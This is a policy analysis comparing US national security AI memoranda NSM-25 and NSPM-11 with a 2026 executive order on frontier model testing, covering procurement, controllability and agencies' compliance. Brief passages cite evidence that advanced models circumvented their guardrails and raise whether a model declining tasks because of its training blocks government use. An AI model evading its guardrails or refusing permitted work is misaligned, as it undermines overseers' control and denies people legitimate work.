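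On 3 April 2025, the budget office replaced Biden's rules for civilian agencies with a memorandum, M-25-21. Geltzer told Just Security that he saw a lot of continuity in it. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and test risky systems before using them, although with less emphasis on equity and more on speed. The riskiest category in M-25-21 was also named "high-impact", the term Biden's framework had used for national security systems.

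M-25-21 did not apply to national security systems, but it still affected the rules for them. Biden had ordered the framework to be as consistent as feasible with the budget office's 2024 rules "and any successor OMB policies" (4.2(e)(i)). So from April 2025, the memorandum's wording pointed officials toward Trump's rules as the model for the framework.

### The forecasts of continuity

Ben Buchanan expected most of Biden's AI policy to survive under the incoming administration. In an interview on 9 December 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he predicted "far more continuity than not continuity". He thought the two administrations would disagree about AI in domestic agencies, but he didn't consider the main aims of the executive order and the memorandum especially partisan. These included building AI infrastructure in the United States, making systems safe, attracting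 talent and getting AI into security agencies.

Buchanan also argued that safety rules help a technology advance. Early railroads had many accidents, he said, and once companies and the government agreed on safety standards, the trains also went faster. An administration that accepted this argument could keep the testing even if it cared only about speed. Buchanan stressed that AISI's work was completely voluntary and saw no reason it should not have bipartisan support.

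Shaw made more specific predictions in January 2025, which are easier to check:

| Subject | Forecast | What had happened by early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Trump would probably repeal these provisions first | They stayed until the whole memorandum ended |
| Safety testing | Might survive, because it placed no duties on companies | Continued at CAISI, with a narrower focus on security |
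| Foreign threats | Would continue, perhaps with a more explicit focus on China | CAISI gained the task of examining foreign models |
| Energy and data centers | Would probably expand, without the preference for clean power | The Energy Department sought proposals for 16 federal sites, using any kind of energy |
| Skilled immigration | Uncertain | Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for H-1B work visas in September 2025 |

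Shaw's forecasts about energy and testing were largely accurate. Shaw also expected Trump to single out the provisions on bias, which he never did, but was right that he would object to them. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Shaw had also warned that Trump might find it more convenient to repeal the whole document than to pick out the parts he disliked.

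Buchanan's prediction failed most clearly on immigration. When Trump introduced the visa charge, NSM-25 still directed agencies to bring foreign AI experts into the country quickly. That instruction remained in force for another eight months, even though the charge had made hiring many of those experts much more expensive.

Buchanan's broader claim is harder to judge, because he did not say how much continuity would count as "far more". Several experts reached a similar conclusion when Trump replaced the memorandum. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz, Michael Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in policy for security agencies. He had helped to write the Biden-era policies, so he had some reason to look for their influence. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and had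 less of a stake in those policies, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break".

In the other commentary, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, identified an important change. Biden's memorandum had given the lead on testing frontier models to a civilian standards body, while Trump's replacement moved testing into the security agencies. There had been little sign of this in CAISI's first year, since both Lutnick and the Action Plan had kept it in charge.

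## What replaced the memorandum, and what does the new text assume?

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It is much shorter than the memorandum it replaced and contains far less about AI itself. Trump opened it by stating that AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history, but did not explain why or when. The rest is almost all about how agencies should buy, secure and use AI.

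### Four pillars and eleven deadlines

Trump divided his policy into four "pillars", which are in section 2 of the White House text:

- *Adoption.* Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- *Adaptation.* They should normally use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where security or the mission rules that out.
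- *Assurance.* The AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company or adversary may be able to switch off or alter a system that troops depend on without the government's approval.
- *Accountability.* Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

Eleven of the tasks in NSPM-11 have deadlines, compared with thirty in the public text of NSM-25. Four were due after 90 days, on 3 September 2026: an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan to give agencies enough computing power. The other seven were due after 120 days, on 3 October. They include faster procurement from several vendors, partnerships with companies to protect their models from theft, and standard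 methods for testing AI. Trump also asked for a reserve of outside experts the government could call on, and for a training curriculum.

NSPM-11 has no counterpart to NSM-25's orders on visas for AI workers, electricity and international rules. It does require the State Department to write a strategy for working with allies, but the purpose of that strategy is to share findings about threatening foreign AI.

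### The end of the framework

Subsection 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in a single sentence that does not list the guidance. The framework is almost certainly part of that guidance, because NSM-25 created it to carry out subsection 4.2. If so, its minimum safeguards, yearly inventories and bans on certain uses ended on 5 June, with no transition period.

It is less clear whether the guidance that departments wrote for themselves under NSM-25 remained in force. That guidance was also "associated" with the memorandum. But subsection 3(e) of NSPM-11 requires agency heads to update "all relevant policies and guidance" once the new common rules are out, which suggests that they would still have some to update. A department's lawyers could probably defend either reading.

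Subsection 3(c) was supposed to produce the framework's replacement. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for such systems, and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a governance policy. The policy had to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, Trump's rules for civilian agencies. Since M-25-21 has its own "high-impact" category, the new policy could bring back much of what Trump had rescinded.

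Until the policy appeared, agencies had no common rules written for this purpose. On 4 June, for example, the framework forbade an intelligence agency to infer people's religion from biometric data alone. Two days later, only the agency's own rules and general law, such as the Constitution and privacy statutes, restricted this. The ban on removing humans from presidential nuclear decisions also lapsed, although there is no sign that anyone wanted to use AI in that way. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

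The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, made this gap its main complaint four days after the signing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that NSPM-11 pays only lip service to rights because it gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. That describes the text fairly, although EPIC did not discuss the policy that Trump had ordered in 3(c). EPIC also objected that the accountability pillar refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections cover noncitizens too.

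### The two memoranda side by side

| Point | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory of AI | "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" (1(e)) | "will be among the most transformative technologies" for national security (section 1) |
| Drivers of progress | Algorithms, hardware, investment and training data (1(e)) | None |
| Definition of frontier AI | A general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" (7(a)(v)) | None, though the term appears |
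| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, autonomy, and AI that builds dangerous models (3.3) | None; the tests check that agencies' own systems are secure and work properly (2(c), 5(f)) |
| Commerce Department | Leads voluntary unclassified testing (3.3(c)) | No role |
| Human control | "a responsible human chain of command and control" (4.2(a)), plus the framework's bans | Accountable commanders (2(d)), "controllable" systems (2(c)) and a new weapons directive (3(a)) |
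| Reviews to keep pace | Periodic for the framework, yearly for departments' guidance (4.2(e), 4.2(g)) | Yearly for the weapons directive and agencies' guidance (3(a), 3(e)) |

Trump's "will be" is firmer than Biden's "may", but it is even harder to check. AI could rank second or tenth and still be "among the most transformative" technologies, and the claim has no deadline. The claim is also about national security rather than the economy, so it is not a forecast of transformative AI. Biden had at least named four drivers of progress, which a reader could compare with events two years later.

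Trump may have had less need to explain why general-purpose models mattered. In October 2024, officials were trying to persuade agencies that they did. By June 2026, the military had reportedly used such a model to plan combat operations, and few people in government still needed convincing.

NSPM-11's assumptions are clearer in its orders than in its opening claim. Annual reviews make sense only if AI keeps changing. The planned computing facilities must support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" (4(b)), so Trump, like Biden, expected better models that would need a lot of compute. Subsection 4(a) calls for "closing the capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. This gap matters more the faster public models improve.

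NSPM-11 also treats the copying of American models as a serious danger. It names "malicious distillation attacks" (4(c)), whereas NSM-25 focused mostly on the theft of model weights and other technical secrets. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so the newer text reflects a more pessimistic view of how long a lead will last.

The assumption most open to doubt is that agencies can make AI controllable. NSPM-11 defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives (6(k)), and "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system (6(f)). These definitions come closer than NSM-25's list of nine risks to the problem of a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Trump told agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt has these properties (2(c)). But he also told them to prioritize research on how to achieve these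 properties (5(d)), and agencies can't fully give the assurance while they still need that research.

### Did NSM-25 deserve the criticism?

Trump wrote in section 1 that "previous administrations" had imposed "undue bureaucracy", encouraged dependence on single vendors and made it hard for troops to get the most advanced technology. The White House fact sheet made these complaints about NSM-25 by name, called it outdated and also accused it of "ideological mandates".

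The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit. NSM-25 and the framework created a lot of new paperwork, such as inventories and yearly reports. The procurement timetable was also slow, whereas NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to review and update their own procedures. But Biden's memorandum was also meant to speed up the use of AI. Subsection 4.1(d) begins "To accelerate the use of AI in service of its national security mission", and 4.1(g)(iii) directed agencies to approve AI systems faster. The fact sheet does not name a project that NSM-25 delayed.

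Whether NSM-25 contained "ideological mandates" depends on what counts as ideology. Biden did tell agencies to manage the risk of discrimination and bias (4.2(c)(i)(C)), and he wanted new AI infrastructure to be consistent with American "goals for managing climate risks" (3.1(e)(iv)). A critic could reasonably object to both. Much of the rest concerned civil liberties, privacy and the law, which Trump also tells agencies to respect in NSPM-11. His ban on AI that embeds "ideological bias" is itself a rule about values.

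The charge about single vendors does not fit the text. Biden told the government to promote "industry competition when selecting contractors" (4.1(a)). The procurement working group had to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete, so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems" (4.1(e)(ii)(C)). The best argument for the White House is that Biden also wanted consolidated purchasing of general-purpose systems (4.1(k)(i)(B)), which could have concentrated business in a few companies. But the fact sheet itself mentions that in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks.

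### The dispute behind the vendor clauses

The single vendor the White House had in mind was almost certainly Anthropic. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that during contract negotiations in February 2026, the company insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a federal court later issued an injunction against the designation.

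Two clauses in NSPM-11 follow from this dispute. Subsection 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on. A company also may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Subsection 3(b) orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors.

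The first clause is hard to satisfy if a model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can always turn them off. Agencies will probably want copies on hardware they control. The clause could also slow repairs, since a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw must get approval before making a material change. It also leaves open whether a company is preventing the use of its model if the model's training leads it to decline certain tasks.

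Under an exception to the second clause, an agency head can keep a banned company for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report the decision to two White House advisers within 30 days. Biden's framework had also allowed waivers of up to a year, but those were for safety practices.

The reason an agency might want the exception soon became clear. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) cites reports that the NSA was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws made it hard to give up. A policy of using many vendors works best when their models are nearly interchangeable, which they were not for hacking, at least for a while.

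In the commentaries he and Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen pointed out that the government has claimed control over deployed systems, but NSPM-11 does not establish whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a lawful use. Nguyen thought Congress should decide.

### The executive order of 2 June

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of NSM-25's tests of what frontier models could help an attacker do. An order that Trump signed three days earlier, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers part of that work.

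The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a voluntary scheme. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before attackers have the same tool.

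Klare described this as a review before public release, but the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners. If the partners received a model a month before the public did, the government could have it about two months before the public. Subsection 3(c) of the order bars using the section to create a licensing requirement.

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Fudan analysis notes that early drafts had a longer and stricter review.

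*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier AI. That is true of Trump's executive orders but less true of his administration as a whole, because CAISI had remained the industry's contact for testing.

The order took over one part of NSM-25's testing program. Biden had told the NSA to develop classified tests of hacking ability (3.3(f)(ii)), and Trump gave the same agency much the same job with more authority. The order leaves out the other subjects on Biden's list. Suppose a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The AI Safety Institute was supposed to look for that ability under NSM-25. Under the June order, the model would not be "covered", and the government would have no presidential instruction to ask for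 the model. CAISI could still test it by agreement with the developer.

The order goes further than NSM-25 by setting a capability threshold. A fixed level of hacking ability would also keep older dangerous models covered, unlike Biden's relative definition. A specialized hacking model could qualify too, because the order does not require covered models to be general-purpose. However, crossing the threshold only makes a model eligible for a voluntary scheme, and outsiders cannot check where the threshold is. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme.

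The Commerce Department is only one of several bodies that officials must consult under the June order, but it has separate powers under export control law. It used them on 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, were subject to export controls everywhere outside the United States and for foreigners inside it. The Fudan analysis reports that Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models worldwide. Access returned on 1 July.

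### How outside experts reacted

Experts disagreed about whether Trump had loosened or tightened the government's approach, largely because they compared NSPM-11 with different things. Klare compared the two June documents with Trump's 2025 policies and saw a "more cautious, custodial stance". He attributed the change partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented their guardrails and partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. EPIC compared NSPM-11 with Biden's framework and concluded that it removed protections. Both comparisons are sound, since Trump demanded more testing and accountability in 2026 than in 2025 but fewer specific safeguards than Biden had.

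Michael Horowitz, who found mostly continuity with Biden's policy, agreed with the emphasis on human accountability but doubted that people would trust this White House to enforce it. He wrote that the administration had spent eighteen months showing that it believed executive power has no constraints, so the same words meant less than they would under another president. He also asked how the country would benefit from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

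Nguyen was more favorable. He described the policy as "assured intelligence", in which a government that cannot build frontier models uses contracts, testing and several competing suppliers to make sure it can rely on them. He wanted Congress to write the main elements into law and to pay for independent evaluation.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the memorandum "an important step" in a statement Rocco published in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. He praised its attention to technical staff, secure computing, testing and the rules for autonomous weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, The Next Web reported.

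### Which orders had agencies carried out by December 2026?

All eleven deadlines had passed by 3 October 2026, but it is hard to confirm that agencies met any of them. Only two of the tasks, the joint strategy on AI risk and the standard testing methods, mention publication, and both required White House review first. The annex is classified. Agencies could have changed procurement, built shared collections of data and models, and set up training courses without announcing any of it.

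The autonomous weapons directive should be easier to check, because the Pentagon published the 2023 version. The update was still pending in late July. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed updating because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether Hegseth had issued a new version. NSPM-11 did not cancel the 2023 directive, so the existing rules would apply in the meantime.

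On 30 September, four weeks after the directive was due, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the Pentagon's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

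NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a defense bill that would put parts of the directive into law, including some of its testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests.

Compliance with written rules is also a problem. A congressional watchdog reported in October that, according to officials, AI weapons and other projects the Pentagon was building did not always closely follow its existing guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

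There was no sign by early December of the new governance policy, the only document that could replace the framework. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems on 12 June, a week after making it responsible for the policy. The White House text of that directive also required the committee to set baseline cybersecurity requirements for all national security systems and make the systems' owners meet them. Unless the committee and the budget office had issued the AI policy, perhaps in classified form, American security agencies had been using frontier models for six months without common rules on which uses were off limits.
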